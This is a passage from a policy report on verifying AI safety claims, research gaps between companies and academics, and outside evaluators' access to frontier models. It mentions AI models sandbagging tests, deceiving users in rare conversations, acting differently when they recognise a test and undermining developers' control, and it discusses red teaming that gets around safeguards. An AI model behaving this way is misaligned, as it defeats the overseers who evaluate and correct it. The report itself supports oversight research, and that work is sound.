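AI researchers have some tools that nuclear inspectors lacked, because software can reveal one fact about a file or a calculation while hiding the rest.

| Technique | What it can show | What it may still leak | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing without seeing the weights | How a model answered certain questions | The questions, to the model's owner; the answers, to the tester | Routine, but proof of which model answered is experimental |
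| Secure hardware | Which program ran on which data | The agreed result, and anything that a flaw in the hardware reveals | On sale for cloud computing, but too weak against a state that holds the machine |
| Cryptographic commitment | That a file has not changed since a certain date | Almost nothing, if nobody can guess the file's contents | Routine for files, experimental for training |
| Releasing methods but not data | How to repeat a test on another model | Techniques for getting more out of a model | Routine |

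**Testing without seeing the weights** usually means using an API, but a company could answer the tester's questions with a more cautious model than the one it sells. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking a few random parts of the model's calculation, because models that give substantially different answers also differ in the numbers they compute along the way. If switching models changes half of the parts, five random checks have a 97% chance of catching it. If the company changes only 1% of them, five checks have about a 5% chance. The method is therefore poor at catching small alterations, and it assumes that the developer trained the original model honestly.

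**Secure hardware** can hide the questions as well as the weights. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting the computer's owner see inside, then signs a statement of what it ran. A company could put in its model and a government its questions, and only the score would come out. Cloud companies already sell such protection, mainly against other customers and dishonest staff, but a rival government might own the building and take the chip apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the gap between commercial protection and protection against such an opponent "remains substantial but is narrowing".

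Both sides must also trust the maker of the security chip. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a signature from an American processor if they suspect that American intelligence agencies influenced its design. Publishing the chip's design would let experts from both countries examine it, but they would still have to check that the factory had followed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by recording the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would then have to check this raw evidence of how the centre is using its computers against the owner's account.

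A **cryptographic commitment** is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. CAISI could publish a fingerprint of its secret questions before a test, and British officials who later received the questions could confirm that the Americans had not replaced them, though they would still have to judge whether the questions were any good.

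*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends the idea to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The developer records fingerprints of the model at many stages. An auditor then picks a stage, loads the saved data into a secure enclave, repeats that part of the training, and checks that the result matches within a small tolerance. The auditor can thus confirm, without seeing the weights, that the developer did the training it described.

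It is much harder to prove that a developer did not carry out a second, secret training run. Inspectors would have to account for how every relevant chip spent its running time, and they can only do that for chips they know about. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. Relying on inspections would reduce the wait for new technology but require each government to reveal more to its rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, adds that researchers have yet to examine many of the practical questions in detail.

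**Releasing methods but not data** is the least ambitious approach and the only one with a record between the two rivals. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that outside observers have found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for severe risks increasingly resemble American and British ones. The laboratory could adopt published methods without joining a formal project or seeing anyone's secret test questions. Washington cannot tell from the laboratory's results whether any particular Chinese model is safe, but American experts can at least interpret them.

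### Should rivals share anything?

Even if all of this is true, there are still reasons to oppose cooperation. A rival that receives a safety method can move its own safety researchers to work on capabilities. Joint projects also let each side learn who the other's best people are and what worries them. And cooperation may give the rival's products an undeserved reputation for safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers a joint AI project for the United States and its allies, and describes it as unlikely that they would invite adversaries, because the models could be strategically important. But it suggests that the project could become the main place for monitoring AI in the way that arms control treaties monitor weapons. A country could therefore oppose joint development with a rival and still support joint verification.

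Supporters of cooperation reply that refusing to share leaves a country exposed to its rival's mistakes. The Singapore document notes that the risks of open-weight models spread across borders and that nobody can recall the weights after release. A Chinese laboratory that releases a model without good safeguards can endanger Americans, and vice versa. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and share news of their most advanced internal models. This would help prepare for verification and help each government see whether the other was close to building catastrophically dangerous AI. But in the models described earlier, this kind of information can make a close race more dangerous, so the case for sharing safeguards is stronger than the case for sharing news of abilities.

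Much of the disagreement is about how a rival would use what it received. Suppose a shared safeguard would cut the chance that a rival's model causes a disaster abroad from 2% to 1%, and that such a disaster would cost the sharing country $1 trillion. Sharing is then worth $10 billion to that country, which should refuse only if helping its rival would cost it more than that. But if the rival responds by releasing riskier models, and the chance of disaster falls only to 1.8%, sharing is worth $2 billion. By this calculation, a filter for weapons questions is a good candidate for sharing because few customers choose a model for its filter. A method for making agents reliable is a weaker candidate, since the rival would probably use it to deploy more agents.

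## Why companies and academics want different things from safety research

A safety method may go unpublished even if it would give rivals no advantage, because many of the people who could develop it work for companies that have their own reasons to keep it private. Companies and academics need each other for safety research, yet they seldom write papers together. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities had published since 2020, and found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups.

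### Five differences

| | Company | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| Question worth asking | Is this model safe and useful enough to sell? | What is true of models in general, or of their effects on people? |
| Time for an answer | Before the next release | As long as a grant or doctorate lasts |
| Who may read it | Whoever the company chooses | Anyone, including critics who want to repeat the work |
| What brings rewards | A better product and fewer scandals | New findings under the researcher's own name |
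| Who pays | Customers and investors | Governments, foundations and often companies |

The best-documented examples of these differences spoiling a joint project come from social media, where academics have worked with companies for longer than in AI. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several.

In one current project, Meta is giving four academic teams data about teenagers on its platform, but the teams may not ask what content the teenagers saw or shared. Meta's researchers had found that eating disorders or related subjects made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Privacy is a good reason to restrict such data, but this restriction prevents the academics from investigating the harm that Meta's staff had already found.

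Delay damaged an earlier project, Social Science One, whose members waited almost two years for Facebook data. A doctoral student with five years of funding would have spent about 40% of that time waiting. After publishing several papers, the members learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta left them out on purpose. Academic timetables, in turn, are too slow for companies. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, and a journal can easily take that long to review one paper.

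Different incentives caused problems in a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 American election. The academics needed stable conditions for their experiments, while Meta needed to avoid blame for anything that went wrong. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, so the platforms carried less of it than usual while the researchers were measuring them. A responsible company might have done the same without a study under way, but the journal reviewers did not know about the measures and could not account for them.

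Projects that rely on free access can also end when a company wants more revenue. After X (formerly Twitter) withdrew affordable data access for academics, it told some of them to delete everything they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

AI companies' customers pay for some safety research. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, predicts that governments and businesses will be more cautious buyers than consumers, which gives companies that sell to them more reason to invest in safety. But customers mostly pay to protect themselves. A bank, for example, will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but has no reason to fund research on whether chatbots make teenagers lonely.

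### Which topics each side studies

Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 papers from companies and universities as safety and reliability research. This research made up a larger share of the companies' papers on generative AI (16%) than of the universities' (12%), but the companies concentrated on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended, and on tests before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

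The universities published about 2.3 times as many papers on generative AI as the companies, after adjustment for each institution's share of the authors. They published nearly seven times as many on misinformation and six times as many on medical uses, but only 1.2 times as many on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors. One would expect this pattern if companies mainly studied the faults that paying customers notice.

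Some topics received little attention from either side. Only 16 university papers and six company papers dealt with persuasion, flattery and similar effects on behaviour, and none covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on overlooked AI risks, suggests two reasons. Academics under pressure to "publish or perish" choose topics where they expect quick progress, and companies' money and computing power draw universities towards the companies' interests. It acknowledges that these explanations rest heavily on its authors' perceptions.

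Strauss and colleagues' counts will have missed some relevant work because the team used an AI model to classify papers and searched titles and abstracts for keywords. The counts also could not include studies that companies kept private.

Companies and academics can each do work that the other cannot or will not do. A company can change how it trains a frontier model and see whether the model becomes safer, or try a safeguard on real conversations, as Anthropic did with its nuclear classifier. Academics can compare companies' products without an employer that favours one of them. They can also study harms that no company wants to publicise, and they train most of the researchers companies later hire.

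### Computing power, staff and pay

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or 92%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. The research group Epoch AI judges which models are notable, considering technical advances, historical importance and citations. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest models had already risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

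The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Most academics can use very little of it. Most of the 50 academic researchers surveyed for *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) had only a handful of chips at a time.

Universities can't match companies' pay either. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. A graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computer science, pays $37,000 a year. By 2020 almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America were taking jobs in industry, up from 21% in 2004, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Some of them now do safety research with far better equipment, but their move leaves fewer people outside a company who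 can check its work.

A university team has little computing power, so it usually has to study a small model or one whose weights are public. If it finds a way to stop a small model from deceiving users, it may be unable to check whether the method works on a frontier model. A company could run that check in days, but it would have to give the check priority over using the same chips for its next product.

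### What companies publish

Most published evidence that companies are reviewing research more strictly comes from their own staff, often anonymously. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had toughened its reviews and introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They mention commercial secrecy as a possible cause, but also DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models.

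In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that an economist had left the company over the issue. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. Its strategy chief had told staff that the company was not only a research institution and had to take responsibility for outcomes. An academic might reply that people outside the company also need the findings to prepare for those outcomes.

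Companies can have good reasons for reviewing papers, since some would help attackers or competitors. But review distorts the public record when it blocks unfavorable results more often than favorable ones. Suppose a company tries ten useless safeguards, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. There is a 40% chance that at least one will. If the company publishes only the apparent successes, readers will not know about the other attempts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on failed measures against hate speech.

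Companies also release less of what others need to repeat their work. In 2020 about as many notable models came with open training code as without any, but by 2025 developers withheld the code for 80 of 95, according to Stanford HAI. Even when companies publish, they often do so late. DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems in mathematics, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, as Scientific American notes. In June 2026 a group of mathematicians complained in the Leiden Declaration that companies release results "on market timelines", according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). They asked that joint work with industry meet the same standards as other academic research, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026).

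Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades leading AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the wages they pay for data work. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

These averages exaggerate the rise and perhaps the fall. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, while in 2024 companies submitted their own reports and could disclose new information. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's own score also fell, from 60 to 31. The new indicators may explain part of that drop, but the added companies cannot. Companies disclosed least about training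 data, computing power and how people use their models after release. Academics need information about that use to study the effects on users that both groups have neglected.

### Research that companies pay for

AI companies support academics with grants, fellowships, free computing and part-time jobs. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. These included one-year, $150,000 fellowships for graduate students, with half the money for computing. Anthropic's fellowship for outside safety researchers has paid $3,850 a week, which would come to about $200,000 over a full year. A student can therefore earn several times as much working on a company's preferred questions as on an NSF fellowship.

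Such ties are common. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had at some point taken money from or worked for large technology companies. It also reports that an article on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Meta's research blog lists more than 1,000 recipients of its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. Some recipients may never have published anything from their grants, so these numbers do not show how many broke disclosure rules.

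The strongest evidence that company money affects conclusions comes from other industries. Medical studies paid for by drug and device makers report better results for those companies' products, and scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. In AI, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by big tech companies receive more citations, cite one another more, and cite recent work more. It measured citations rather than conclusions, so it cannot show whether company money leads researchers to present AI as safer.

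A company could influence a field's findings through its choice of whom to fund, without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose 50 researchers use short experiments that detect a harm 20% of the time, and 50 use long ones that detect it 60% of the time. If each writes one paper, 40% of the papers report harm. Now suppose a company funds only the first group, so its members write three papers each while the others still write one. The share of papers reporting harm falls to 30%, although every researcher is honest and uses the same method as before.

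Choosing how to analyse results can have a similar effect. In the 2020 election study, people who left Meta's platforms cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 1.5%, but the researchers did not treat the result as statistically significant after correcting for the many effects they had tested. Such corrections are good practice, but Meta had used a looser standard in a study of its products' benefits to well-being, and the election result would have been statistically significant by that standard.

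Supporters of company funding reply that much of this research would not exist without it. Few public grants cover large experiments on AI models, and outsiders can get usage data only from the companies. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to separate universities from industry completely. They accept that joint work gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps their ideas reach real products. They ask journals to require independent ethical review and fuller disclosure, and to consider whether a company saw the results before deciding to publish. These steps would help readers judge a study, but they would not fund the research that companies choose not to support.

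### Fear of losing unpublished ideas

Two disputes in September 2026 gave academics another reason for caution. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had taken its research direction from their work, and whether their private Codex material had contributed to the solution.

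OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denies that its researchers or AI agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. The company initially added that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That week, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that competition among AI companies could damage their subject, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

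On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery of an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished information with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), he worried that this information had helped train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

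Neither scientist has shown that a company used private data, and outsiders cannot inspect the records that might show whether one did. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two major problems. It then ran about 10,000 AI agents on Navier–Stokes, at a cost of millions of dollars. A promise not to read users' files does not protect academics from a company that can start work on the same problem after hearing only a rumour, with far more computing power than they have.

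Safety researchers face the same risk when they try an unpublished method on a company's model, although neither dispute was about safety research. They may be glad if the company adopts the idea quickly but still need the credit to get a job. Business accounts offer some protection, since OpenAI says it does not train on their data by default. Users of personal accounts can opt out. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their university's computers don't have to rely on such a promise, but most universities would need more computing power to run a large one.

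### Public computers and grants

Governments have begun to provide some of that computing power. The NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give academics computing time, data and models. Companies donated much of what it offers, including up to $1 million in credits from OpenAI for research on safety and AI's effects on society. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version, or about $430 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies may invest in 2026. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, or roughly 0.03% of the world's AI computing capacity. California's SB 53 set up a group to design a public computing cluster, but the legislature would have to fund it.

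These public schemes could still make a large difference to safety research, which seldom requires training a frontier model from scratch. A few hundred chips are enough to examine a large open-weight model or retrain it in several ways. The schemes would help most if they reserved computing time for work that companies neglect and for repeating companies' published experiments, neither of which brings academics much credit.

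Companies can also fund research through grants without choosing the questions themselves. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from several funders, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and OpenAI added $7.5 million in 2026. The companies do not each choose their own grant-holders, but researchers still depend on the companies being willing to contribute again. Government money can be just as uncertain. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, and Congress did not reject most of the cut until January 2026.

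Public money cannot buy all the data and model access that academics lack. It can pay for a long study of how chatbots affect teenagers, but the conversations belong to the users and are stored on the companies' computers. Researchers can run any model whose weights are available on a public computing cluster, but they need the owner's agreement to run the newest Claude or GPT model there.

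## What outside evaluators may see and publish

When a company lets outsiders study its newest model, it also decides how much they see and how much of that they may share. Most outsiders get only the access any customer can buy. A few now work in the company's offices, where they see much more but cannot publish all of it.

### Levels of access

| Access | What outsiders can learn | What stays hidden | Why companies restrict it |
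|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | How the product treats its customers | Whether a refusal came from the model or a filter | Rivals can copy the model by distillation |
| API without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards | Why the model acts as it does | A stolen account would give an attacker a dangerous tool |
| Hidden reasoning | Whether the model noticed a test or planned to deceive | Reasoning that the model does not write down | Rivals could train on it, and some of it is embarrassing |
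| Internal documents | How the company monitors its models, and past failures | Whatever staff left out | Trade secrets, and admissions that could reappear in a lawsuit |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and what retraining could make it do | How the company uses the model | A thief would have a permanent copy |
| A desk inside the company | How staff apply their own rules | Whatever the company does not show | All of the above, plus engineers' time |

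Testing through an API can show that a model has an ability, but it is a poor way to show that the model lacks one. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR's assessment relied partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, and METR said a more confident one would need more time and information.

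Companies have given selected testers deeper access for some time. Testers of biological and hacking risks used GPT-5 with and without safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some organisations could also read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reading this text can expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

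A team without enough computing power can do little with a model's weights. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The company asked outside experts to criticise its method rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated it.

Rare faults are a good reason to let evaluators see a company's records. Suppose a model tries to deceive its user once in 10,000 conversations. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations through an API has about a 10% chance of seeing this, while an evaluator who can search a million stored conversations should find about 100 cases. Stored conversations also show how the model behaves in ordinary use, which may be worse than how it behaves when it recognises a test.

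Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider with only an API account cannot find out, for example, whether anyone at the company reads the alerts.

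Companies' worries about security are reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, and they refer to the model by a codename (METR, 2026). This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work.

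### Account bans and the safe-harbour proposal

Many safety tests involve getting around safeguards, so researchers without a special agreement risk losing their accounts. The artist Reid Southen, for example, was testing whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from films when the company banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too.

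Researchers may also fear being sued under hacking or copyright laws. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from a law against breaking digital locks. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own services, which an exemption would not have changed. That left the companies as the most likely source of protection.

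Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had proposed such protection that March in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) They asked companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules on disclosing what they found, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies had already promised similar legal protection to people who report ordinary security flaws. To protect accounts, a company could let universities or another trusted body vouch for researchers, or offer an independent review of suspensions. More than 350 people signed a letter in support.

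A company gives up little by promising not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, because it can still sue anyone who breaks them. Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder. Leaving a suspicious account open during a review gives a real attacker more time, but suspending it first delays an honest researcher's work.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its existing promise on security research to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. In August 2024 Anthropic began paying invited testers up to $15,000 for finding ways round its safeguards. OpenAI started a similar programme for biological risks in 2025, but required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. These programmes protect people who look for faults that the company has chosen, but do little for, say, a psychologist who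 wants to study whether a chatbot flatters lonely users and publish the results.

### A desk inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised a few outsiders far more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

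Anthropic's programme began with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to examine that information and publish "reasoned conclusions". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team has company equipment and similar access to Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

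A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | Size or length | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and development | Six people | Anthropic can redact within set categories, and decides what falls into them |
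| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developers' control | Six people, four months | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | Two planned assessments | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
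| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Embedded researchers, no fixed length announced | Redactions of confidential information |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can now veto a report from these evaluators, although OpenAI can ask them to delay one. In 2025, OpenAI's contracts with testers required its written approval before they published anything, and kept the contract terms confidential. Anthropic could still veto a review that METR published in October 2026, because their agreement predated the new programme.

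The remaining limits can keep important facts from the public. Apollo's evaluators cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell them unless the company formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, so an engineer's warning might never be published. Apollo does have the right to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and to explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency".

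Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but says that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, a non-profit that studies model behaviour, agrees about its own part in the programme, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects a fuller assessment to follow in early 2027.

### How the arrangements compare with the open letter

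More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter that sets five conditions.

To be independent, evaluators should control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, although it used free tokens (credit for running the models), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Accenture is a doubtful case because it set up a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell AI services. Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, is also doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks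 Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to using several evaluators with different expertise. It has brought in four organisations at once, while Anthropic has given its deepest access to METR alone. But each of OpenAI's evaluators has its own subject, so they may have few chances to disagree about the same evidence.

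The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic similarly limits redactions to fixed categories, but it decides what belongs in them. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", which is much broader, and Transluce's published terms set no expiry date for redactions. The ban on results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because those models may be the company's most capable. The letter also calls for direct contact with company boards. OpenAI does better on this point, since a safety committee of its foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report.

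**Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators should not have to fear being sued or losing funding for reaching unwelcome conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but its published terms do not mention lawsuits or future funding. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

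**Access equal to that of senior staff.** METR's access at Anthropic comes close to meeting this condition. OpenAI's agreements do not, because they limit each team to the material its task requires.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic wrote a full version of its August 2026 *Risk Report* for internal use and a redacted one for the public. METR read the full version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

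Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If each new version is more capable, their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will not hold for long.

The full version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this, but without the examples, readers cannot judge how much weaker it was, and other companies cannot check whether their own monitoring has the same weakness.

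METR called its review "relatively lightweight". It worked only from Anthropic's report, so it could not check whether the report left anything out. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did not use it. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all its conclusions.

METR had much better access for two documents that it published on 5 November. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version Anthropic put the speed-up just below two and added that it might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from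 one of the private indicators. The public wording fits that figure, but it would also have fit 1.5.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Its companion, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

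Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the November assessment. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The October review had no redactions, but it was much less thorough. Evaluators with more access see more secrets, so this difference is to be expected, but it means that readers have to take the best-informed assessments largely on trust.

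Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same, and even the news that it had done so might make them hurry. But governments and the public need the same evidence to decide whether development is going too fast.

### Depending on the host

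In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before Anthropic's announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. METR had itself disclosed the ties, and that it works in a building shared with staff from some AI companies.

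METR says it is funded by donations, and it has a policy on conflicts of interest. This protects it from the most obvious pressure, but an organisation that studies unreleased models needs access as much as money. An evaluator that loses access to a company can no longer do its main work there, and a competitor known for being milder may replace it. Years earlier, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that METR had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

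METR's publications are the best evidence that it is not anxious to please the companies that host it. It called one host's risk report far from adequate, told readers that withheld evidence pointed to weaker monitoring, and disclosed that its own assessment left out most of its key evidence. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a company should stop work on a valuable model.

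Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them. Even so, they can become too deferential. David Beim, a finance professor whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked to review its supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, found that its staff had been reluctant to challenge the banks. Legal powers would help AI evaluators, and rotating staff between companies might help too.

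In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. An auditor checks accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control. Experts who see the same evidence can reach different conclusions, as METR and Anthropic researchers found with much of the redacted material. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that many people can debate what it means. Where evidence has to stay secret, a second team could check it, as with secret weapons tests.

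Governments could make evaluators more independent by paying them from a common fund and giving them a legal right of entry. The Illinois audits will be compulsory from 2028, but embedded evaluation is voluntary elsewhere in the United States. Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

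## Why rival AI companies find it hard to cooperate on safety

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two companies can also examine each other's models directly. Their staff know how frontier models tend to fail and have enough computing power to run large tests. But the companies compete for the same customers, and American law treats some agreements between competitors as crimes, whatever the motive.

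### What companies have shared

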